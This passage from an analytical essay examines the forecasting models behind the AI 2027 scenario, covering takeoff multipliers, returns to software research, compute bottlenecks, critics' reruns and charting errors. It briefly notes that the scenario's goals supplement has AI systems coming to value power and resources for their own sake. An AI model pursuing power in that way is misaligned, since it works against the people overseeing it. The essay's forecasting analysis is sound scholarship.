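If $h$ is five years, the central value, the accumulated research has to grow from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If $h$ is ten years, crossing the gap takes 60 years. The forecasters' 80 per cent range for $h$, from one to 25 years, gives a gap of 2.3 to about 390 years. The upper end is close to the 380 years they report.

For the last gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that reaching superintelligence would take 1.5 more jumps of the same size, with an 80 per cent range of 0.3 to 7.5. The central values give about 80 human-only years, and the full simulation gives a median of 95 with a range of 2.4 to 1,000,000. The formula produces such large figures when its inputs are high. For example, if $h$ is ten years and the last gap contains 7.5 jumps, people would need about 2.6 million years. They thought their upper figure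 was probably too high, though they noted that progress might slow dramatically if nobody could add more chips.

Even with a multiplier that rises from 250 to 2,000, a million human-only years would take about 1,700 calendar years. An estimate with a range this wide is consistent with almost any scenario for what happens after a superintelligent AI researcher arrives. Lifland said on AXRP that the human-only years are the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

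### How they estimated the multipliers

A superhuman coder would make coding perhaps a hundred times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. The forecasters listed ways a company could use almost unlimited coding labour to get more from its chips. It could give most of its chips to the most important project and start each new experiment as soon as the last one finished, which they thought would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less waste would each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. Because the AI coders would share blind spots, the forecasters also multiplied by 0.8 to 1. The product of these factors is about 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

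The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters rejected this because it felt too high, and used surveys instead.

The forecasters began by imagining that every researcher works thirty times as fast with the same number of chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that a tenfold cut in computing power would leave them at about 60 per cent of their normal speed. The forecasters lowered this to 40 per cent because research at leading companies depends more on computing power. They calculated that a thirtyfold cut would leave researchers at 22 per cent of the speed they would otherwise reach, so the company would do research about seven times as fast as before. Their formula, $0.4^{\log_{10}30}$, gives 26 per cent, and correcting this small error would raise the estimate from about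 seven to nearly eight.

The forecasters then multiplied by 3 for having thirty times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, and reduced the result to account for lack of diversity. This gave 26. Another survey had asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar scenario, and after adjustment their answers gave 24. Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, from the forecasters' own survey of eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the agreement is less surprising than the forecasters said it was. They settled on 25.

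The multiplier for the superintelligent AI researcher also comes from that survey. The median answer of the eight respondents was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as the best researcher instead of the median one. Two such steps give a factor of about ten, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. A further factor of eight for superintelligence gives 2,000. The survey is about differences between people, so it is weak evidence on how much better an AI could be than any of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw no sign that the best people were near a limit, and thought it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the top of the human range.

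In the scenario, the multiplier keeps rising to a million by 2035. That number fails the test of revision, because the forecasters wrote that the story would go basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. They put little effort into the number for that reason.

The forecast timing depends heavily on the multipliers. FutureSearch's forecasters thought people alone would need 11.5 years to cross the second gap, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but expected the crossing to take one calendar year instead of 0.3. Their answers imply an average speed-up of roughly 12, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's central values imply about 64.

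### The parameter that decides whether progress accelerates

Economists start from the relationship between research effort and results instead of from milestones. Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His model divides the economy, including AI research, into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. As it does, it speeds up research, and people also invest more. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 per cent of them. In the median simulation, AI went from 20 per cent of tasks to all of them in three years. A 10,000-fold increase in that time requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year.

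With Davidson's original parameters, AI could do every cognitive task in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that updating the model moves the median date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson did not design this simulation to cover what happens after AI takes over all AI research. What happens then depends mostly on the returns to software research, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is therefore proportional to $K^r$, where $K$ is cumulative effort.

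Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips do twice as much research. To double efficiency again, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so the next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last. Since the AI works twice as fast, the time needed changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{(1-r)/r}.$$

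When $r$ is above 1, this factor is less than 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes three months, all ten take about 19 months when $r$ is 1.2 and a little over six years when it is 0.8. The difference grows with further doublings. When $r$ stays at 1.2, even infinitely many doublings take only about 9.2 times as long as the first, while at 0.8 the total time grows without limit.

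In reality $r$ must eventually fall, because software can only become so efficient. Davidson's default limit was a trillion times the efficiency of the time, or about forty doublings. Epoch AI's default limit in *GATE* is 10,000 times, or about thirteen doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered that limit far too low.

### Estimates of r

Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. He measured how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an older system's performance, and compared this with the growth of research effort. He then doubled the result, because new algorithms also enable abilities that the old ones could not.

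Kokotajlo and Lifland thought doubling was not enough. They pointed out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. If no amount of computing power could give some old algorithms a new ability, a measure of compute savings would miss most of the improvement. This is a real problem with the efficiency measure, but it doesn't establish the right value.

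They derived their own value from the human-only years, assuming that research would speed up fivefold while cumulative effort grew from 10 to 15 years. That is 2.3 doublings of speed for 0.6 doublings of effort, which makes $r$ about 4. The AI Futures Project later gave lower values for the 2025 model, 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. The 1.56 figure fits the last gap, where the multiplier doubles three times while cumulative research grows from 34 years to 129, or 1.9 doublings. All these values are above 1, so the takeoff accelerates throughout.

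*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology: a company gets more AI research from each unit of computing power, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The two effects are not interchangeable, because research tasks depend on one another. In the extreme case where no task can make up for another, people limit research output as long as any task still requires them. Cutting the human-only share from 20 to 10 per cent would then double output, but making the AI ten times as efficient would add nothing.

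Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, with both expressed as logarithms. The return equals this ratio when both efficiency and effort grow steadily. They assumed that each had roughly tripled every year, which gives $\ln 3/\ln 3=1$, the threshold.

Other estimates they list would move the return to either side. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and effort triples, the return is 2.1. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold, as one study found for the initial training of the largest systems, it is 0.8. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If companies' total research effort is growing much faster than it used to, the same progress implies a lower return.

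### When experiments need more chips

These estimates combine researchers and computing power into one quantity called effort. But better software gives a company more AI researchers without giving it more chips. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that $r$ is probably near or below 1 once an estimate accounts for this. Even if $r$ starts above 1, they expected it to fall after less than a tenfold gain in software efficiency.

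The size of this effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two count equally and a company gets a hundred times as much labour with the same chips. Research output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output only doubles, and adding more labour can't raise it any further.

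Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for leading AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Their alternative model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the largest systems. It gives an elasticity close to zero, which means that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. They had only limited data on wages and research computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The difference between the two estimates shows that the two sides need to settle whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

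Kwa's model for METR falls between these extremes, with an elasticity of 1. If AI did all the research labour and the number of chips stayed fixed, the effective value of $r$ in his equations would be $\alpha/\beta$, the exponent on labour divided by the exponent for how quickly improvements get harder. His middle values give a ratio of about 0.3, so each doubling would take roughly four times as long as the last. The ratio exceeds 1 only when both exponents are near the favourable end of their ranges.

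But Kwa's simulations also include growing numbers of chips and people. In most of them, AI efficiency still rises by a factor of a thousand to ten million by 2035, even though AI never does all of the research. A slow software loop would therefore rule out *AI 2027*'s ten-month takeoff, but very large changes could still happen over a decade.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that a company can get much more from the chips it has. The people they surveyed thought that, with the same computing power, a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed entirely by median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that it would progress about 2.5 times as fast as a company with the present mix of researchers. AI companies also pay their top researchers extremely well, which would make little sense if computing power were all that mattered. Kokotajlo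 and Lifland rejected the related argument that a task taking 10 per cent of researchers' time limits the speed-up to tenfold. If an AI chooses experiments that are five times as informative, research can go five times as fast even if each experiment takes as long as before.

This is a good answer to the claim about researchers' time, though it doesn't show that an AI could choose so well. The high pay is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows that good researchers are valuable to a company whose stock of chips is growing rapidly, while the takeoff forecast assumes a fixed stock.

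Training the improved systems may pose a further problem. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been much greater for large systems than for small ones. In an extreme version, AI capability equals $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, a company with a fixed number of chips can make no more progress, however many AI researchers it has. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they were building larger systems every year, and they might have found different ones if the number of chips had stayed fixed.

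### Research taste in the later model

The AI Futures Project rebuilt the takeoff forecast around what it calls *research taste*, the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. In the AI Futures Model, taste acts as a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much value from each experiment.

The model's second stage begins once AI has automated coding and ends when AI matches the research taste of the company's best researcher and people become obsolete in AI research. The third stage leads to superintelligence. Additional coding labour speeds up research less and less because the company runs out of chips for experiments. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that in the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold if research taste stayed at its present level.

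He explained the condition for acceleration with two parameters, $M$ and $\beta$. A tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to raise research effort by a factor of $10^M$. The next tenfold gain requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of $10^\beta$. If $M$ is greater than $\beta$, taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty. The ratio $M/\beta$ therefore serves the same purpose as $r$.

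The AI Futures Project's central values are 0.248 for $M$ and 0.315 for $\beta$. The ratio is about 0.8, and each doubling of research speed takes

$$2^{0.315/0.248-1}\approx1.2$$

times as long as the last. In the central case, better taste alone doesn't produce an explosion. In the 2025 model, each doubling had taken about 0.7 times as long as the last.

The lower result comes mainly from a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The forecasters based it on how fast AI had moved from median to top human performance in other fields and on surveys of how much researchers' taste varies, rather than judging the gap between milestones directly. They estimated $\beta$ by running the model over roughly the previous decade and matching its output to actual progress. These methods rest on better evidence than the guesses about human-only years, but AI may not improve at choosing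 experiments as quickly as it improved at other skills.

The result is also very uncertain. In 38 per cent of the simulations, taste alone makes successive doublings faster, and in 17 per cent the acceleration is at least as strong as in the 2025 model. Superintelligence can still arrive if doublings slow down, because the new model lets the company keep adding chips. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26 per cent chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent in his own forecast, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy.

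Kokotajlo trusted the model less to predict takeoff than to predict when automated coding would arrive. He thought the dispute over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one parameter, and he expected little such evidence within a year.

Some evidence has appeared since. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. The later stages of the takeoff model depend on this skill. But METR's staff had AI systems design evaluations for them and found none useful, so skill at choosing between options may not extend to inventing good ones.

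### A test on systems that already exist

Takeoff forecasts mostly concern AI systems that do not exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the loop in 2026 was strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no additional people or computing power. Their condition multiplies three responses around the loop:

$$\text{return to research}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

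Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient. The authors measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Past systems gained about 15 points on the index for each tenfold increase in computing power, so $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5. If better software works like additional computing power, raising the index by one point requires roughly 15 per cent more efficient software. With a return to research of 1, that requires about 15 per cent more research. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

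Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is well below the 15 per cent threshold. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach it.

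The authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is less than 5 per cent a point. Gains in engineers' productivity also overstate the effect on research, because research needs chips as well as people.

The threshold is less certain. If the return to research is 2.1, as the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, AI has to add only about 7 per cent per point, and Anthropic's own figure would exceed that. So the finding that the loop falls short depends on which estimate of past progress is right. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year of rapid improvement, so the latest systems may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

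*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infectious diseases, to express a similar threshold. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. An AI company could cross this threshold before anyone noticed. When $r$ is 1.2, for example, if the first doubling takes 100 days, the second takes 89, a difference that would be easy to mistake for chance. Progress could also be fast for other reasons while the reproduction number stays below 1.

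Acceleration can also stop soon after it starts. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that part to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short spurts of growth because AI helps most with work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster. It helps less with designing a new kind of system, which researchers can judge only after expensive tests.

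For the same reason, AI could become far better at AI research while improving more slowly at other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected much of an AI's research skill to carry over to other tasks, so they allowed only half a jump for extending it to every cognitive task. If that half-jump comes last, it would take about twelve days under their central values and formula for calendar time.

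## Whether the story or the model came first

The takeoff forecast starts in March 2027 because the superhuman coder arrives then in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the month from *AI 2027* rather than calculating it, and forecast what would follow. It is harder to tell whether the story or the model came first in the other supplements, because the authors worked on the story and most of the models at the same time.

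### How the authors wrote it

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft, with a little help from Kokotajlo, in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Larsen joined about six months later, and Dean worked part-time for most of the project.

The date in that first draft came from Kokotajlo, whose median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, was 2027 when the team started writing. It cannot have come from the published time-horizon model, because METR did not publish its measurements until 2025. Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Companies had done little training on such tasks, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also thought AI would saturate every benchmark he knew of by 2027 if trends continued. He has since said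 that he also used a crude early version of what became the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

A number existed before the story, but it was mostly one forecaster's judgement. His teammate Lifland expected AGI in the mid-2030s at the time, and if Lifland had picked the date, the team might have written a scenario about 2035 instead.

Kokotajlo later compared memories with Lifland and listed how each supplement had affected the story. The table combines his account with Lifland's interview.

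| Supplement | When the authors worked on it | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | First version in early 2024 | Authors copied its figures into the text |
| AI goals | Early versions before they settled the plot | Supplied the AI systems' final goals |
| Security | Alongside the drafts | Supported the theft of the AI system and informed the cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | Simple version early, full version late | Influenced the choice and spacing of milestones |
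| Timelines | Crude version early, full version late | Mostly a check that 2027 was plausible |

The compute figures pass the test of order because they came before the scenario. But Lifland also said that the authors could adjust them after writing it without changing very much. That is a bad sign on the test of revision, since it suggests the figures had little effect on the plot.

The goals supplement may have shaped the ending more than any other supplement, although it relies least on arithmetic. The authors did not know what an advanced AI would want, so they wrote out several hypotheses and used the most likely one in the story. In that hypothesis, the AI systems come to value power, resources and other things that are useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

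The order is harder to establish for takeoff. The team first used a simplified version of Davidson's model to write a practice scenario, which they mostly scrapped. They used later work to decide which milestones to include and how much each should speed up research. Kokotajlo thought an early version of their own takeoff model might also have changed the story's pace significantly, but neither he nor Lifland could remember for certain, and dated drafts would be better evidence.

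Lifland said the finished timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. Moving the main events to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the authors made few such changes. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. He has said the team considered moving the story back by about a year but decided it was too late. The change would have taken a lot of time and, in his view, would not have affected the story's implications. They published it as it stood and stated in a footnote that their medians were somewhat later.

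His view of the implications is reasonable if the lesson is that AI could soon automate its own development, but it is less convincing for the politics. The committee that chooses between racing and slowing down meets in October 2027. If it met a year later, the meeting would fall just before an American presidential election.

Kokotajlo also said that the team would have rewritten the scenario if they had concluded from the timelines model that 2027 was implausible. This did constrain the scenario, but only loosely, because Lifland's published range ran from 2025 to 2039, and a range that wide does not make any one year near its start implausible. Even after post-publication corrections, the time-horizon model with Lifland's parameters gave about a 30 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

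### The story's dates and the models' medians

| Milestone | Story | Model median |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | August 2027 (time horizon) or December 2028 (benchmarks and gaps) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |

The medians for the superhuman coder use Lifland's parameters and come from AI Futures Project's reply to titotal. Lifland's preferred method, benchmarks and gaps, puts the milestone 21 months later than the story does. His overall median was even later, in 2030, because he thought the factors missing from the models were more likely to delay AI than to speed it up.

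The other medians come from the takeoff forecast, which assumes the story's starting date. They match the story closely until superintelligence, which arrives four months earlier in the story than in the model. The authors could still have based the story's timing on their model, because the simulated medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, as in the story. The overall median is later only because a gap could be very long. The story follows a run in which nothing takes unusually long. A reader could fairly call that run central, but the model gives a better-than-even chance that superintelligence comes later.

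The assumed starting date also affects the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that most obstacles that could rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also have ruled out a superhuman coder that year, so once they assumed the coder had arrived, they could treat many of those obstacles as overcome. Lifland similarly argued on AXRP that if AI automates coding soon, this suggests that automating it took relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, and that the later steps will probably need less too.

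This is sound reasoning about a conditional forecast. It also means that the same forecasters would expect a faster takeoff in a story with an early date than in one with a late date. The story's nine-month takeoff therefore isn't separate evidence for the 2027 setting.

### A benchmark curve that the code never used

The benchmarks-and-gaps method begins by estimating when AI will saturate RE-Bench. The write-up shows a logistic curve fitted to past scores, with an 80 per cent range for saturation from early 2026 to early 2027. But titotal read the code and found that it used neither the scores nor the curve. The forecasters had entered their own ranges instead, August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland.

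The curve itself depended heavily on judgement. The forecasters had tested ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 and found that the choice made little difference, but all of those ceilings are above 1.5, the score that counted as saturation. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached saturation. When titotal used a program to fit the ceiling, the result implied that AI's scores were already close to their maximum, which titotal did not believe either.

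Titotal accused the forecasters of leaving their ranges out of the write-up, then found the ranges in a table, withdrew the charge and apologised for calling the omission a falsehood. Titotal maintained that readers would still think the curve's result went into the simulation.

AI Futures Project conceded that the write-up was not fully clear but denied that it was misleading. The forecasters had given different dates, which they could not have done if they had all used the curve's result. They had also explained directly under their forecasts why they departed from it. The first three months of 2025 had passed without a new record on RE-Bench, so they thought the curve was slightly too fast.

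That explanation works for Lifland, whose median was later than the curve's, but not for Jurkovic. A curve that is too fast is a reason to choose later dates, yet his range starts and ends earlier than the curve's.

The project has since added a sentence saying the dates were "informed by but not only derived from" the curve. It also broadly accepted titotal's view that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, blamed this largely on lack of time, and left the step out of its next model. The curve fails the test of use because deleting it would not have changed any simulated date.

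### The chart that people shared

A chart in *AI 2027* itself reached many more readers. It appears in a note explaining the forecast of a superhuman coder in early 2027. Dots show the time horizons METR had measured for past systems, and a curve rises from them to tasks that would take a skilled person years. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon gets 15 per cent easier, whereas the timelines model used 10 per cent.

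Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve did not come from the model and was only "meant to give a rough sense" of it. The authors had chosen its shape to reach a superhuman coder at about the right time, and used the steeper 15 per cent as a crude allowance for AI's help with research.

The chart also had ordinary mistakes. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out METR's two earliest systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The authors told titotal that horizons so short were not meaningful, but the chart kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was 8 seconds. The curve fits worse when the missing points are restored.

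Well after titotal's critique, AI Futures Project discovered that the code had not produced the intended curve. Each doubling of the horizon was supposed to take 15 per cent less time than the last, but the code applied the reduction to each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm*. Doubling a logarithm squares the original number. Measured in seconds, for example, a horizon of 8 would become 64 and then 4,096, which is over an hour, whereas two ordinary doublings would take it only to 32 seconds.

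The project compared the published curve with the model's runs, using only those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The curve lay at the edge of these runs, with much faster growth in 2025, but reached a similar value by the start of 2027. The curve the authors had intended to draw fell well within the range of the runs.

People used the chart to judge the forecast. When new OpenAI models fell on the curve, Alexander wrote that the result seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo said the data were consistent with the superexponential prediction but that it was "way too early to call".

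AI Futures Project apologised for the error but argued that the mistake had understated the case for fast progress. The model's central run has shorter horizons in 2025 than the published curve, so the same results would have been above the central run. The project was right about the direction, but results above a model's path show that the model was too slow that year and do not confirm the shape of that path. The project agreed that the results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, rather than whether each doubling was taking less time than the last.

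The project's own check on later data contains a small error. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The doubling time is about 7 months if counted from Claude's release in February. The project got about 4 months by counting from the model's publication on 1 April, but it took the interval to be 3.2 months when it was 4.2. The correct interval gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months.

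Lifland had planned to replace the illustrative curve with a real run of the model before publication, but he ran out of time. The team has since revised the note and added real runs to the chart. The original chart's wording supports the defence that it showed the capability progression in the story and was never presented as a model result. But the chart appeared in a note about why the authors forecast an early date, so a reader would naturally have taken it as one of the reasons.

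### Whether to publish a rough model

Lifland's main argument for publishing is that people cannot avoid guessing when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to weigh a high cost now against benefits spread over a whole career. She is in effect assuming that AGI is far away if she ignores it, and avoiding all major commitments because the future is uncertain means acting as if it might be close. Lifland would rather she wrote down a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives before she graduates, and asked whether the degree was still worth it.

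Titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast and recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty". Lifland agreed with the advice but replied that it is hard to follow without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, which gives a 0.3 per cent chance during a three-year degree. It could also mean giving some weight to the views of the heads of AI companies, many of whom expect AGI soon. A student might reasonably make different choices in the two cases.

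Publishing a model also lets other people find its mistakes. AI Futures Project had offered to pay for criticism, and gave 500 dollars each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting the problems they found, along with a few smaller ones the team found itself, moved the time-horizon model's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. Critics could not have made such corrections to a bare statement that AGI felt close. Kokotajlo also described examining someone else's analysis, published by a forecaster at OpenAI, that he disagreed with. By going through it, he found an estimate of the cost of running advanced AI that he thought was wildly too high.

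Titotal had no quarrel with science fiction, or with "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise, but objected to people treating such models as rigorous research, attaching them to a story and promoting the result on podcasts. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website. They could all see that the story came with detailed research, though few would have read the code, and titotal knew of people who were making life decisions because of it. Titotal thought a model needs either a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching real data before anyone relies on it for such decisions, and that the *AI 2027* model had neither.

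The authors replied that they had never claimed the certainty of physics. The front page describes the scenario as "informed by" trends, wargames and expert feedback, and compares the project to military wargames about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict a war exactly. The timelines supplement had no equally explicit warning until the authors added one stating that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

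They also pointed out that the scenario had gone viral and the timelines model had not. This is true, but it supports titotal's case more than theirs, because a model that few people read can still make a story more believable if everyone knows it exists. The review process added credibility in a similar way. The website mentions feedback from hundreds of people, but a member of the team later wrote that almost none of those who received the timelines write-up seemed to have looked at it. The same person estimated that the model had taken about 5 per cent as much effort as the scenario.

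Lifland's own forecasts are a small test of whether modelling improves on intuition. A year before publication, his median for AGI was in the mid-2030s. Work on the first timelines model, along with METR's new data, brought it forward to about 2031. After the team rebuilt the model, his median returned to 2035, roughly where it had started, though he told AXRP that he might soon move it to 2034. Errors in the first model were part of the reason an experienced forecaster moved several years towards the story's date. He now understands far more about why he holds his view, but anyone who changed their plans after reading only the first version relied on the less accurate model.

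A writer can also tell a story without a model. Titotal entered *Slopworld*, a story about the dangers of mediocre AI, in a contest for alternative scenarios and stated that it was not a forecast. The story doesn't have the authority a simulation might give it, but critics also have no calculation to check, so anyone who doubts its pace can only answer with another intuition.

The strongest objections to *AI 2027*'s presentation would have been fairly easy to address. The authors could have labelled the date as Kokotajlo's judgement, drawn the chart from a real run, and put the warning about intuition on the supplement from the start, all without keeping the model private.

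### A date set by policy

The pace of *AI 2027* ruled out a slowdown ending in which people had longer than two or three months to make AI safe. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried for some time to write one but could not find a version that seemed realistic. China was only a few months behind, and a long pause required more cooperation between governments than they found believable. In the published slowdown ending, the company has just enough time, and the authors thought the company was lucky.

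*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gets the extra time by changing what governments do. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Its authors present this as a recommendation, not a prediction. On AXRP, Lifland accepted the interviewer's description that in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* the authors forecast what governments would do and hoped the technical problem would prove solvable, while in *AI 2040* they hoped for good government and forecast the technology.

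In *AI 2040*, the year 2030 is a forecast, while 2040 is the result of a policy. The 2030 date matches Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time of the interview. Lifland's median for superintelligence was 2036, so the team again built its story around an earlier date than one of its main forecasters expected. If superintelligence arrives in 2032 without any agreement, the forecast will have been slightly early, but nobody will have tested the plan.

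A story like this still uses calculation. A reader of the announcement quoted a footnote in which the project's economic model has world GDP growing by "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The reader rightly suspected a typing error, since that would add 200 zeros to GDP. In the same footnote, the average person's wealth rises about 200-fold, which is presumably the intended figure for GDP too. To rise 200-fold in ten years, GDP would have to grow about 70 per cent a year. According to the footnote, growth would have been even faster without the agreed limits on AI and robots, so the policy comes first and the model estimates its effect.

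Critics of a date that depends on a policy have to argue about whether the policy would work. Another reader thought that an American government worried enough to make a deal with China would probably also take over the AI companies, but could not find that possibility in the scenario. In a separate discussion of AI Futures Project's published plan, a critic argued that controlling data centres would not be enough, because if researchers could still share ideas freely, somebody might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A defender answered that the plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. One contributor to the plan preferred a variant that relies mainly on restricting the supply of computing power, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years.

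Suppose the restrictions begin in 2028, two years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. To delay it until 2040, they must spread two years of progress over twelve, slowing AI to an average of a sixth of its normal pace. A single algorithmic discovery worth one year of normal progress would then shorten the delay by six years.

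## How far dates and plots move when parameters change

The dates in *AI 2027* also depend heavily on a few numbers. Since April 2025, critics have rerun its timelines model with different parameters. The forecasters have corrected the model, replaced it and changed their own estimates, but they have not changed the dates in the story.

### Rerunning the 2025 model

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon in the time-horizon model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, too short for an AI to do anything useful. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder remained mid-2026, while the median moved to 2035.

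The peak and the median behaved differently because the simulation mixes several growth curves. Changing the starting horizon hardly affects the superexponential runs, which form the peak, but it delays the exponential runs by years, which moved the median later.

Titotal also cites a run of the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland prefers, without any speed-up from AI-assisted research. The most likely year again stayed the same, but the median moved four years later. A writer who sets a story in the most likely year can therefore keep that date even after very large changes to the model.

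The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. Lifland added in the AI 2027 timelines supplement that the probability of superexponential growth should be lowered too, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. He built this into the model in May 2025. The share of runs that start out superexponential fell from 45 to 25 per cent, and most of the others become superexponential as the horizon lengthens. Titotal objected that about 90 per cent of runs could now eventually become superexponential, and saw no justification for the delayed switch.

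Lifland's instructions are reasonable, but nobody who follows them can test the starting horizon on its own. Anyone who changes it also has to change two other parameters and judge by how much.

### Two curves through the same data

Titotal's own experiment left the starting point alone and changed the shape of the curve. He fitted the superexponential formula to METR's data, along with a rival he called "quadexp", in which the growth rate rises steadily but never becomes infinite. With $t$ in years from spring 2025, the fitted curves are approximately

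$$H_1=9.5\text{ minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{4.6}\right)^{-7.9},\qquad H_2=9.5\text{ minutes}\times2^{\,2.17t+0.1t^2}.$$

The table shows what they give, counting 160 hours as a month of work and 2,000 as a year.

| Date | Superexponential fit | Quadexp fit |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Spring 2021 | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
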